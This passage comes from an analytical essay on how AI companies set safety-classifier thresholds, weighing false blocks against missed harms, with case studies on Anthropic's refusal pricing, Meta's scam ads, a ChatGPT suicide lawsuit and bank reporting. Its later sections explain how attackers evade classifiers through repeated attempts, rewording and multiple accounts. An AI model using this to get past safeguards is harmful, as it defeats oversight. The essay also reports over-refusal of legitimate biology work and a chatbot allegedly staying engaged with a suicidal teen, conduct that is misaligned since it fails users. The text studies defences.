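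The clearest figure for a customer leaving an AI company comes from a case with a cause other than false blocks. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a statement by the US Department of War that two-thirds or more of its AI workflows no longer ran on Anthropic's models after a dispute with the company about military uses of Claude. Even a very large customer can evidently change supplier within months if it wants to, but this case does not show whether false blocks would be enough to make it want to.

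Anthropic's total sales don't show what false blocks cost it either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, and calls this disappointing after earlier growth. The article offers three explanations: models that perform worse in practice than rivals', rules on retaining customers' data, and users' dislike of recent Opus models. False blocks aren't among them, although they may be part of why people disliked Opus 4.7.

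Growth at that pace could hide many customer departures. PitchBook (2026) estimates Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, which means that the customers it had a year earlier, including those who have since left, now spend 40% more as a group. If false blocks had lowered that figure from 142%, outsiders working from estimates couldn't detect the difference.

### Fewer refusals as a selling point

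AI companies act as if refusals lose sales. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it advertised progress in avoiding "unnecessary refusals to harmless requests". Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 promising about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users, in addition to the cut in biology blocks. Axios treats the release as an effort to keep customers. The release also included a better model, cheaper reuse of text the model had already processed, and new privacy protections, so if customers stay, nobody outside the company will know which change was responsible.

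These advertisements make different claims. OpenAI claims that Astra handles unsafe requests better and refuses fewer harmless ones, which would be a real gain in accuracy. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), scores models on 166 prompts from 32 categories that leading models typically refuse. Higher scores mostly mean fewer refusals, except in three categories, such as suicide and self-harm, where models earn points for refusing. Hermes 4 scored 57.1, compared with 17 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 11.34 for GPT-5. A high score doesn't show whether a model makes fewer false refusals or gives more help with harmful requests.

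Open-weight models limit how strict a company can be, because users can switch to them and whoever runs one decides whether to put a classifier in front of it. Open-weight models aren't necessarily permissive. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b scored 4.79 on the Hermes test, the lowest of all the models listed, but its users can retrain it or choose another model.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimate how refusals affect competition. They used votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to model how users choose between AI systems that differ in quality and willingness to answer. Proprietary systems gave better answers and had larger market shares, but they refused more, which let weaker open-source systems compete for risky prompts. If every system had to follow the same moderation policy, the proprietary ones could gain share.

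That result supports the claim that rivals pick up blocked users, but with two limits. Votes on a free site aren't purchases, and the sales at stake are for risky prompts, some of which a careful company would be glad to lose. A company loses more money when it blocks a customer like a drug developer, who sends a few risky-looking prompts among thousands of ordinary ones and may move the whole account to a rival.

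### Who pays for the computing

Screening uses computing on every exchange. OpenAI reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all of Astra's tool use for misaligned behaviour, a separate system from its misuse classifiers that uses computing in a similar way. Raising a threshold doesn't reduce the computing used for screening, since the classifier still has to score everything. The threshold affects a smaller amount of computing, which consists of the work already done on a request that the classifier then blocks and the second attempt by a fallback model.

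Anthropic used to absorb the first of these. Under the June 2026 version of its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, a request blocked before the model had written anything was free and didn't count against the customer's rate limit, the cap on how much a customer can send in a given time. The current version charges for such blocks in three categories: biology, help with developing competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Blocks for cybersecurity and general harms remain free, but all of them now count against the rate limit. If a fallback model then answers, the customer pays for that answer too, but gets a credit for the cost of loading the conversation into the second model's cache.

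Anthropic says it made the change to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Under the old rule, an attacker could send thousands of variants of a dangerous question and pay only for those that got through. Anthropic chose these three categories because its measured false positives there are low.

The new price is still modest. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The 226,000 attempts that testers made against the exchange classifier would now cost about $4,500 if each used 2,000 tokens and was blocked before any output. That would discourage a hobbyist but hardly a well-funded group, which may find the rate limit a bigger obstacle. Honest users can pay more per block than attackers because the charge depends on length. A researcher who submits 100,000 tokens of documents pays $1 for a refusal, while a 2,000-token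 probe costs two cents.

Biology is a surprising entry on the list of low false positives. Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable models for professional biology research, because the classifiers block a large fraction of dual-use questions, including legitimate ones from paying customers. Biologists may make up so little of the traffic that even frequent blocks barely affect the overall rate. Or Anthropic may count a virologist's legitimate question as a correct flag, because it falls in the category the classifier is supposed to block.

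The rule also changes Anthropic's incentives. The company still bears the computing cost of a false block in cybersecurity, so it gains a little by preventing one. In biology it now gets paid for the blocked request, so it no longer has that small incentive to be more precise. False blocks still annoy customers, and being charged for them probably makes the annoyance worse.

### Cheap blocks and customers who want caution

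Some false blocks cost the company almost nothing. A user whose toxicology question goes to Opus 5 sees a notice and a label, and may get an answer as good as Fable's. A hidden safeguard produces no complaints until users notice it. Anthropic apologised for hiding one of Fable 5's safeguards and made it visible (Fortune, 2026). The experiment by Nahar and colleagues suggests that users accept refusals fairly easily when they are visible, explained and rare, but refusals are not rare for a virologist whom the classifier blocks every day.

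A customer may also want more caution than the AI company's other users do. A bank or school that puts a chatbot in front of the public is responsible for what the chatbot writes, and may accept a few needless refusals. There is little direct evidence that such customers pay extra for caution. Anthropic promoted its safeguards while preparing to sell shares, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, but the company was responding to a researcher's public resignation, and investors are a different audience from customers.

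Companies vary their caution by product. *Dual Standards* (2026) compares how ChatGPT and Gemini handle sensitive statements on their websites and through their developer interfaces. Both moderated more often on the websites, at a rate of 18%. This may be because developers demand fewer interruptions, or simply because they can add their own filters and the general public can't.

### Pricing one false block

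No company publishes what a false block costs it, but a rough estimate shows which unknowns matter. If 1% of false blocks lead to a complaint and each complaint costs $10 to handle, complaints cost the company 10 cents per false block. Computing that the company doesn't charge for adds 20 cents at the list price of 20,000 input tokens, though the company's own cost is lower.

The estimate for departures starts from the 7.6-point drop that Kireyev found for GPT-4o. If about one in a hundred of the users who abandon a conversation this way also cancels, 0.08% of false blocks, or roughly one in a thousand, lose a customer. If that customer pays $200 a month, would have stayed another year, and brings in 50 cents of profit per dollar, the company loses $1,200. That is $1.20 per false block, which brings the total to $1.50.

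The table below changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Resulting cost per false block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks that lead to a complaint | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | $1.41 to $2.40 |
| Cost of handling a complaint | $2 | $10 | $50 | $1.42 to $1.90 |
| Uncharged computing per block | $0 | $0.20 | $2 | $1.30 to $3.30 |
| Profit lost with each departing customer | $120 | $1,200 | $3,600 | $0.42 to $3.90 |
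| Blocks after which the customer leaves | 0% | 0.1% | 1% | $0.30 to $12.30 |

The estimated cost of a false block depends mostly on the share of customers who leave. That share is also the assumption with the least evidence behind it, because it relies on a guess about how often an abandoned conversation leads to a cancelled account. A company can look up its support costs and its profit per customer, but to learn how many customers a block drives away, it would have to run something like the comparison around the threshold.

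Large business accounts need a separate calculation. PitchBook counts more than 1,000 Anthropic customers with contracts above $1 million a year. At ten cents a request, $1 million buys ten million requests, and a false-block rate of 0.05% gives 5,000 false blocks a year. The chance that any one block loses the account must typically be below one in a thousand, because at that rate the company would almost certainly lose the account within the year, and these customers' spending is growing by 40%. Suppose all 5,000 blocks together add one percentage point to the chance of losing the account. With $500,000 of annual profit at stake, the expected loss is $5,000, or $1 per block. But if the blocks fall on the one task the customer bought the model for, and the customer is certain to leave as a result, each block costs $100.

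At $1.50 each, the 50,000 daily false blocks in the running example cost the company $75,000 a day. The classifier catches 90 harmful exchanges a day, so on commercial grounds alone it is worth running if an average miss would cost the company more than about $830. That break-even figure rises to about $6,800 if 1% of false blocks lose a customer, and falls to $167 if none do.

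## What a missed harm costs, and who pays

At break-even, an average miss would cost the company about $830. The damage to other people may be far greater, but the company counts it only if it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or lost business.

### When the company bears only part of the harm

Let *s* be the share of a miss's harm that the company bears. A miss then costs the company s × C_miss, and its own cheapest threshold is

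C_fp / (C_fp + s × C_miss).

Suppose a false block costs $0.50 and a miss does $50 of harm.

| Share of the harm that the company bears | Company's best threshold |
|---|---|
| 1,000% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

A company that bears 1% of the harm will let through an exchange that has a 40% chance of being harmful, because blocking it would cost an expected 30 cents in annoyance, while letting it through costs the company an expected 20 cents. The expected cost to everyone else is $19.80.

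The company's share of the cost of a missed harm can also exceed 100%, because a fine can be larger than the damage that prompted it. The company then blocks more than it would if it weighed everyone's costs.

The company bears some of the harm to outsiders only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to the company and makes the company pay. If victims notice a tenth of misses, trace half of those and recover a fifth of their losses, the company's share of the harm, *s*, is 1%.

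The formula treats the $0.50 as the company's own cost, but users bear part of the cost of a false block, such as an afternoon's lost work. The threshold is distorted only when the company bears different shares of the two costs. If it bore just 1% of each, its threshold would return to 1%. A chatbot company probably bears a smaller share of the cost of a miss, which gives it a reason to let more through, because the victim, unlike a blocked customer, may have no dealings with the company.

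### Meta's 95% threshold

The best-documented example comes from advertising. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta (the investigation is reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. It charged likely scammers below that threshold more to win ad auctions, a surcharge it called a "penalty bid".

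Under the cost rule, a 95% threshold means C_fp is 19 times C_miss. Meta was therefore acting as if one wrongful ban were as bad as 19 missed scammers. If 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, Meta would keep all of them as customers, including about 90 scammers.

The ratio of 19 is an inference from the threshold, and Reuters does not report that anyone at Meta calculated it. The systems' 95% may not be an accurate probability. The alternative to a ban was a surcharge, so the ratio compares the harm of a wrongful ban with the harm a scammer still does after paying extra. A wrongful ban is worse than a blocked chat message because it can cut a small shop off from its customers. But scammers can also do great damage. The FBI seized $214 million in proceeds from one stock fraud that reached victims through Facebook and Instagram ads.

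Meta also has a reason for leniency that chatbot companies mostly lack. Its advertisers pay for each ad, so when it bans a scammer, it loses a paying customer. Most chatbot users pay a flat fee or nothing, and even a developer who pays by the token brings in only cents for a harmful exchange. If a missed scammer brings in revenue *R*, the miss costs Meta s × C_miss − R. When *R* is larger than s × C_miss, Meta profits from the miss, and if these were the only costs, it would do best never to ban anyone.

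Meta's own figures suggest that *R* was larger. The company expected regulators to fine it up to $1 billion over scam ads. In a November 2024 document, staff wrote that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", which they judged almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that this was company policy.

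Managers also limited the cost of enforcement. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. A manager noted that the limit covered both scam ads and harmless ads blocked by mistake. Making fewer mistakes therefore didn't free the team from the limit, whereas a classifier that makes fewer mistakes uses up less of Anthropic's budget of 0.1% of *WildChat*. Even a team that made no mistakes would have reached Meta's limit after removing about 4% of the $3.5 billion, if no other ads had taken the empty slots. Other ads usually fill those slots in an auction, so the team could have removed more. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

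Meta gave large advertisers more leeway than small ones. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Large advertisers run more ads and so have more chances to collect strikes, which may explain part of the difference. The bank in Elkan's example, by contrast, refuses large payments on weaker suspicion than small ones.

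Stone said the documents "present a selective view". Meta had estimated internally that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue would come from scams and other banned ads. Stone called that estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" but gave no corrected figure. He said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025. He also said that in tests of the penalty bids, both scam reports and total advertising revenue fell, which suggests that Meta was not using the bids simply to make money. Meta planned to reduce the share of revenue it made from scams and other banned ads to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and to 5.8% in 2027.

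The clearest evidence that revenue affected enforcement comes from a second Reuters investigation, about Meta's Chinese advertisers. In 2024 a special team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. In May 2025 staff found 800 accounts that had brought in $28 million from rule-breaking ads in a month. Most of that money came through agencies whose flagged ads stayed up until a person reviewed them. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, and another said no because "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said that the team had always been temporary, that the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

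Meta's misses were common and easy to see. In 2023 its safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. The second premise of the claim about commercial pressure is that misses are hard to see and that other people bear the harm. At Meta only the second part was true, but that seems to have been enough for commercial pressure to have its effect.

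Competition did not require this leniency either. Meta staff concluded in April 2025 that scammers found it easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google's. By then, Google had been checking its advertisers' identities for several years.

### Fines, lawsuits and what Meta does about them

Interaksyon's *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), which carries a third Reuters investigation, describes how Taiwan made Meta stricter. Regulators ordered large platforms to verify the identity of every advertiser and told Meta it would pay $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta calculated that ads worth about $342 million a year, or 18% of its Taiwanese advertising, had been breaking its rules. Fines on 1,900 unverified scam ads would have equaled that revenue. Staff calculated that leaving Taiwan would be cheaper than disobeying, and Meta hurried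 to comply.

Taiwan's digital ministry says that investment scam ads fell by 96%. The ministry had also begun scanning ads with its own AI system and taking reports from citizens, so the drop wasn't all due to verification. In Meta's own tests in the markets that required verification, scam ads fell immediately by up to 29%. Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations, and most of the pressure on the company came from the threat of much larger fines.

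But Meta's systems showed the blocked ads more often to users in other countries, which recovered much of the lost revenue. "This would go for harm as well," staff noted. A country that makes a company pay for the harm it misses may protect its own residents partly by shifting that harm to people elsewhere.

Meta did not adopt worldwide verification, which it estimated would cost about $2 billion to set up and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or nearly $8 billion based on 2024 sales. It also estimated that possible European and British rules making it liable for users' scam losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion. Liability on that scale would have made missed scams cost Meta nearly as much as verification, although verification would have prevented only some of them.

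A company can also lower *s* by making its misses harder to find. In Japan, Meta staff worked out which words regulators were searching for in its public ad library, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scams that came up. Their stated aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone said there was nothing misleading about this, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. But deleting the ads that regulators are most likely to find reduces the scams they see by a larger proportion than it reduces the scams on the platform.

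Governments in the United States have begun to sue Meta over scam ads. The US Virgin Islands sued first, in December 2025. California's Santa Clara County followed in May 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). The county argues in its *Initial Complaint (Meta Scam Advertisements)* (2026) that penalty bids keep scammers in the auctions and raise prices for honest advertisers. In October Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scams, according to Horwitz and Paul's *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (2026). The state seeks a penalty for each violation, compensation for consumers and the surrender of Meta's gains. Surrendering the gains would remove *R* from the calculation. Meta calls the suit unfounded and says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year.

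The claims in these cases are still unproven. Two much larger sums concern harms other than missed scams. The day before Rhode Island filed its suit, a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for misleading consumers about the privacy of their data. In August, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by nearly all US states that it designed its platforms to addict children. Both sums make the $1 billion that Meta once expected to pay look low.

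Private victims have had less success. Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects online platforms from many claims over what their users publish. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes two suits over Facebook ads that promoted Chinese penny stocks. One court accepted Meta's Section 230 defence because the plaintiffs had focused on how Meta's algorithms spread the ads. The other rejected the defence because Meta's generative AI had allegedly helped to write the ads, but later dismissed the case under federal securities law. The Consumer Federation of America is also suing Meta over scam ads, and Meta argues that its terms of service rule out the suit, according to Winters of the federation.

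The second court's reasoning may matter more for chatbots than for advertising, because a chatbot company's own model writes the whole answer. The company will find it harder to argue that somebody else wrote the harmful words.

### Lawsuits against OpenAI over suicide

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed on their behalf, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

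OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

The complaint describes a classifier whose flags did not lead to effective action. If its figures are right, a lower threshold was not the main thing missing, because even a threshold of 90%, which would have caught only 6% of the flagged messages, would have singled out the same user 23 times. The complaint also says that the last photograph he uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0% for self-harm, so a threshold would not have helped then either. A classifier would have needed to consider the earlier conversations to recognise what the photograph meant. In May 2026 OpenAI announced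 in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that ChatGPT now looks for signs of risk that emerge over time.

A false positive here may harm users as well as annoy them, because it can cut off somebody in distress. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to respond with empathy and point people to crisis lines. The Raines allege that, to keep users engaged, OpenAI in May 2024 replaced a rule of refusing to discuss self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation, then relaxed its rules again in February 2025. OpenAI says holding people's attention is not its goal.

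On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines first filed their suit, OpenAI announced a change to its thresholds in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The post acknowledges that some content had got past the blocks, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity. "We're tuning those thresholds so protections trigger when they should," the company wrote. It said it had planned to publish later, but that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises made it important to say more immediately. This is fairly direct evidence that known misses can lead a company to adjust a threshold to catch more harm, though OpenAI published neither the old thresholds nor the new ones. The lawsuit may not have been the reason, since engineers may already have been working on the problem.

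The family learned of the conversations only by searching his devices after his death. Otherwise, according to the complaint, ChatGPT's role would have stayed hidden. Families often search a phone after a suicide, so this kind of miss is easier to trace than many others. But someone who loses their savings to a scammer cannot see the scammer's chats. A state can sue on behalf of such victims, as Rhode Island has done against Meta.

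Even rare lawsuits can make misses expensive. The classifier in the running example catches about 33,000 harmful exchanges a year. If one in 10,000 of those would otherwise have led to a $10 million payout, the company would face about three payouts a year without the classifier. The average cost per miss would be $1,000, which is above the break-even figure of $830. If only one in 100,000 led to a payout, the average would be $100, and avoiding lawsuits would not be enough to justify running the classifier.

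### Banks that report too much

Governments require banks to report transactions that might be money laundering, and penalize them heavily for misses but lightly for false positives. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), Takáts argues that large fines can make these reports less useful.

In the model, a bank sees an imperfect signal of whether a transaction is criminal and decides whether to report it. The government investigates some transactions, and fines the bank if it finds money laundering that the bank did not report. It never fines the bank for reporting an innocent customer. Let *p* be the probability that a transaction is criminal, *I* the chance that the government uncovers an unreported crime, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of filing a report. The bank saves money by reporting whenever p × I × F > c, so its threshold is

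c / (I × F).

Doubling the fine for an unreported crime halves the probability of crime at which a bank should report a transaction. Suppose that 1% of transactions are criminal, the bank's signal is right 90% of the time, the government uncovers a tenth of unreported crimes, and a report costs $50. A transaction that looks suspicious then has an 8.3% chance of being criminal, and one that looks innocent has about a 0.11% chance. Once the fine passes roughly $446,000, the bank does best by reporting even the transactions that look innocent. Precision falls from 8.3% to the base rate of 1%. The bank now reports every criminal transaction, but it reports every innocent one too, so the reports don't help investigators tell them apart.

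Very small fines also fail, because they give the bank no reason to watch its customers. Takáts therefore expects that as fines increase, prosecutions will first rise and then fall.

American figures fit this pattern. Total fines grew sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The average yearly increase in reports from banks and similar institutions rose from about 20,000 between 1997 and 2000 to about 45,000 between 2001 and 2004. The people banks wrongly reported included Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. But these are national totals over a few years in which the 9/11 attacks changed what investigators were looking for, so they can't show that fines caused the decline.

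Evidence from Italy is mixed. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) studied banks before and after inspections and found that inspections led them to file more reports, and not just more low-quality ones. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) used Italian data from 2009 to 2012 and concluded that false positives had probably increased while misses had decreased. It inferred the fall in misses from a theoretical model, since nobody can directly count the crimes that banks overlook. It also cites research in which Dutch banks came to file fewer and better reports. Penalizing banks for misses evidently doesn't have to ruin their reports. Inspecting how a bank makes its decisions may give it better incentives than fining it for each missed crime.

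Takáts proposes lower fines, a period in which banks with a good record are safe from fines, and a fee for each report, which would make banks pay for false positives. US regulators are moving in a similar direction. In April the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, FinCEN (2026), proposed letting banks concentrate their resources on higher-risk activity. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) interprets the proposal to mean that regulators should pursue significant or systemic failures rather than minor technical ones.

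### Which harms come back to the company

Banks and Meta differ mainly in who pays for each mistake. A bank pays for a miss when investigators trace the money through its accounts, but pays little for a false report, which the customer usually never learns about. Meta lost revenue with every ban, while victims bore most of the cost of the scams it missed. Commercial pressure pushes a company towards missing more harm when outsiders can't trace the misses back to the company and make it pay for them. If they can, and the payments are large enough compared with the cost of false positives, the company is pushed towards blocking too much.

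An AI company is unlikely to go as far as the banks in Takáts's model, because its customers notice false blocks and can leave. But the condition can vary between classifiers within the same company. The Raine complaint contrasts OpenAI's handling of self-harm with its refusal to reproduce copyrighted books. A publisher can compare ChatGPT's output with its own text and sue. That fits the condition, but a more innocent explanation is that refusing to reproduce a novel doesn't endanger the user, whereas refusing to talk to a suicidal teenager might.

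Catastrophic misuse is harder to classify. After an attack with a biological weapon, investigators would search hard for anyone who had helped, and a chatbot's logs might lead them to the company. But the company could not pay for all the damage. If it were worth $500 billion and the attack did $10 trillion of harm, *s* could not exceed 5% even if a court took everything the company owned. Once the damages are enough to bankrupt the company, a worse catastrophe costs its owners nothing more, so liability gives them no additional reason to prevent it.

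## Setting the threshold by the severity of the harm

A company can choose to count all of the harm when it sets its threshold, regardless of how much it would have to pay for. The threshold should then be far lower for help with a biological weapon than for an insult, and the cost rule determines how much lower. But for the worst harms, the rule produces a threshold that nobody can apply.

### One rule, three harms

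Suppose a false block costs $0.50 whatever the subject, while a miss costs $50 for an insult, $50,000 for a fraud and $50 million for help with a biological weapon. Most people who get help with a biological weapon will never hurt anyone, but if one in a thousand does $50 billion of damage, the average cost of a miss is $50 million.

| Cost of a miss | Threshold | Exchanges with that score per ten harmful ones |
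|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1% | 1,000 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million |
| $50 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 billion |

The right-hand column shows how hard each threshold is to check. A score of one in 100 million is accurate only if about one in 100 million exchanges with that score is harmful. To find ten harmful ones, reviewers would have to read about a billion exchanges with that score, which is as many as the service in the running example handles in total in ten days.

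Existing scores are far less accurate than that. Researchers usually measure their accuracy by the average gap between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report a gap of about 9 percentage points for their own safety classifier and 14 for a rival, Qwen3Guard. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a classifier with a gap of 4.3 points, which a simple correction reduced to 1.5. A second classifier, which reasons before giving its verdict, put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so moving the threshold between them would change almost none of its decisions. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine models and found them overconfident in general and significantly miscalibrated against jailbreaks.

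These gaps are averages over all scores, so they don't measure the error near zero, where the threshold would lie. But a classifier whose scores are off by several points on average is unlikely to be accurate to eight decimal places there.

Even if the classifier's scores were perfect, the company would block most questions in a field. Suppose the model handles 2 million biology exchanges a day, and one dangerous request arrives every ten days. The average biology question then has a one in 20 million chance of being dangerous, which is five times the threshold. The company should therefore block every biology question that the classifier can't show to be at least five times safer than average. If a dangerous request arrives only every hundred days, the average question falls below the threshold and the company should let it through. Whether biologists can use the model at all therefore depends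 on a tenfold difference in the rate, and nobody knows the rate that precisely. Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic.

### Fixing the recall first

A classifier can rank requests well even when its probabilities are wrong. Elkan noticed this in naive Bayes classifiers, which usually rank examples correctly but tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. He recommended finding the threshold by experiment.

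The *Neyman–Pearson* approach needs only the ranking. The company sets a minimum recall by deciding what share of severe cases it can tolerate missing, then minimises false positives within that limit. Since a higher threshold never adds false positives, the company chooses the highest one that still achieves the minimum recall. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) compare this approach with the cost rule in *Imbalanced classification* and point out that the costs are sometimes "difficult or immoral" to assign.

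To compare the two approaches on the same traffic, suppose the company can choose among five thresholds for its 2 million daily biology exchanges. The last three columns of the table show the cost of false blocks, at $0.50 each, plus the expected cost of misses, at $50 million each. The columns differ only in the assumed frequency of dangerous requests.

| Recall | False blocks a day | Daily cost, one every 10 days | One every 100 days | One every 1,000 days |
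|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | $1,001,000 | $101,000 | $11,000 |
| 90% | 10,000 | $505,000 | $55,000 | $10,000 |
| 95% | 40,000 | $270,000 | $45,000 | $22,500 |
| 99% | 400,000 | $250,000 | $205,000 | $200,500 |
| 100% | 2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Under the cost rule, the best recall is 99%, 95% or 90%, depending on a rate the company doesn't know. A company that requires at least 95% recall makes the same choice in every column. It needs enough dangerous examples to measure recall, but it doesn't need to estimate how often such requests arrive or how much damage they do.

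Like a false-positive budget, a minimum recall implies a price for a miss. If one dangerous request arrives every ten days, raising recall from 95% to 99% would cost another $180,000 a day and prevent one miss every 250 days, or $45 million per miss prevented. Raising it from 90% to 95% would cost only $3 million per miss prevented. A company that stops at 95% is therefore acting as if a miss costs between $3 million and $45 million.

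For common harms the cost rule works better. A $50 harm that occurs 1,000 times a day also puts $50,000 a day at stake, so if the classifier performs equally well on it, the last column applies. But this time the company can count the harmful exchanges and see that 90% recall is cheapest. A 95% minimum would more than double the total cost. It makes sense to keep strict minimums for the harms that nobody can count or price. (Meta drew a loosely similar line in 2025, when it reserved automatic scanning for severe violations and left lesser ones to user reports.)

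### How many dangerous examples a minimum requires

A threshold that catches 95% of a company's test examples won't necessarily catch 95% of all such examples. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, chose thresholds in the equivalent way on 1,000 simulated data sets. The thresholds met a 5% limit on the more serious error in the samples used to set them, but only about half met it in the population the samples came from.

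In their remedy, the developers keep some severe cases out of training, score them, and set the threshold at the lowest score. The true miss rate can exceed 5% only if none of these cases came from the lowest-scoring 5% of all severe cases. With *n* cases, the chance of that is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 59 cases. Limiting the miss rate to 1% with the same confidence would take 299 cases.

With only 59 cases, the lowest-scoring one determines the threshold, so one strange or mislabelled case could force the company to block thousands of harmless requests. A larger sample reduces this risk, because with 500 cases the company can let 16 through and still be 95% confident that it misses no more than 5% of severe cases overall.

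This is a stronger guarantee than the conformal one in the email study, which limits the error rate only on average across calibration samples. The stronger guarantee needs more calibration data and gives a more cautious threshold, so *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) recommends it when a single violation would have serious consequences and enough data exist. Both guarantees hold only while new attacks resemble the held-out ones.

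Some classifiers don't give a score. A developer may instruct a general-purpose model to answer "block" or "allow", and many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities behind the answer. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) adapts the minimum-recall approach to this case by changing the instructions instead of a threshold. The paper's simpler method generates a pool of candidate instructions, tests each on held-out attacks, and keeps those whose miss rate is below the limit with high confidence. It then selects the one that lets the most harmless requests through, or none if no candidate qualifies. In tests on prompt injection (hidden commands in the text a model reads) and leaks of confidential information, the selected instructions consistently stayed within the limit.

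Testing many candidates raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck, so each must pass a stricter test. With 20 candidates, a company that wants the same 95% confidence and 5% limit must test each one on at least 117 attacks instead of 59, even if it misses none.

A strict limit on missed cases can also cause a great many false alarms. Tong and colleagues applied their method to forecasts of state-led mass killings. Only 60 of their 6,365 records preceded a killing, and to keep false alarms to 40% of the other records, they had to accept a limit of 20% on missed killings. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) reduces both errors by letting the classifier leave doubtful cases undecided, but warns that a classifier may make few errors because it seldom decides. A chat service has to give the user some response, so its undecided cases would need a fallback or a human reviewer.

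### When an attacker keeps trying

Recall measures how often a classifier catches a single harmful attempt, but an attacker can make many. At 95% recall, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Lowering that chance to 5% would require a recall of 99.7%.

Real attempts aren't independent, which can raise or lower the figure. Suppose one attacker in twenty knows a trick that always works and the others know none. Recall is still 95%, but only 5% of attackers succeed, however often they try. But attackers also learn from each block, so the twentieth attempt may be much better than the first. Unskilled retries may work too. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that classifiers' scores shift when someone rewords the same content, and that smaller classifiers are less consistent than larger ones. Wording that works once will probably work for the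 next question as well, and the attacker can publish it.

To learn which of these cases applies, a company has to measure recall per attacker as well as per attempt, for example by recording how long each red-team member takes to get a first answer.

Account bans limit the number of attempts. If the company bans an account at its third flag, an attacker who makes independent attempts against a classifier with 95% recall has a 14% chance of getting anything through before the ban. Twenty blocked attempts would require seven accounts. Bans therefore give more protection when new accounts are harder to open.

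Bans also make false positives more harmful. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, about 1.4% of honest users would collect three false flags over 1,000 messages if the flags fell at random. In practice, false flags cluster on people who write about sensitive subjects, so a virologist might lose their account within a week.

### From answered requests to expected harm

Requiring a recall of at least 95% doesn't establish how much danger remains. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate it in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They treat safeguards as an obstacle that takes attackers time to overcome, and ask how many attackers would give up.

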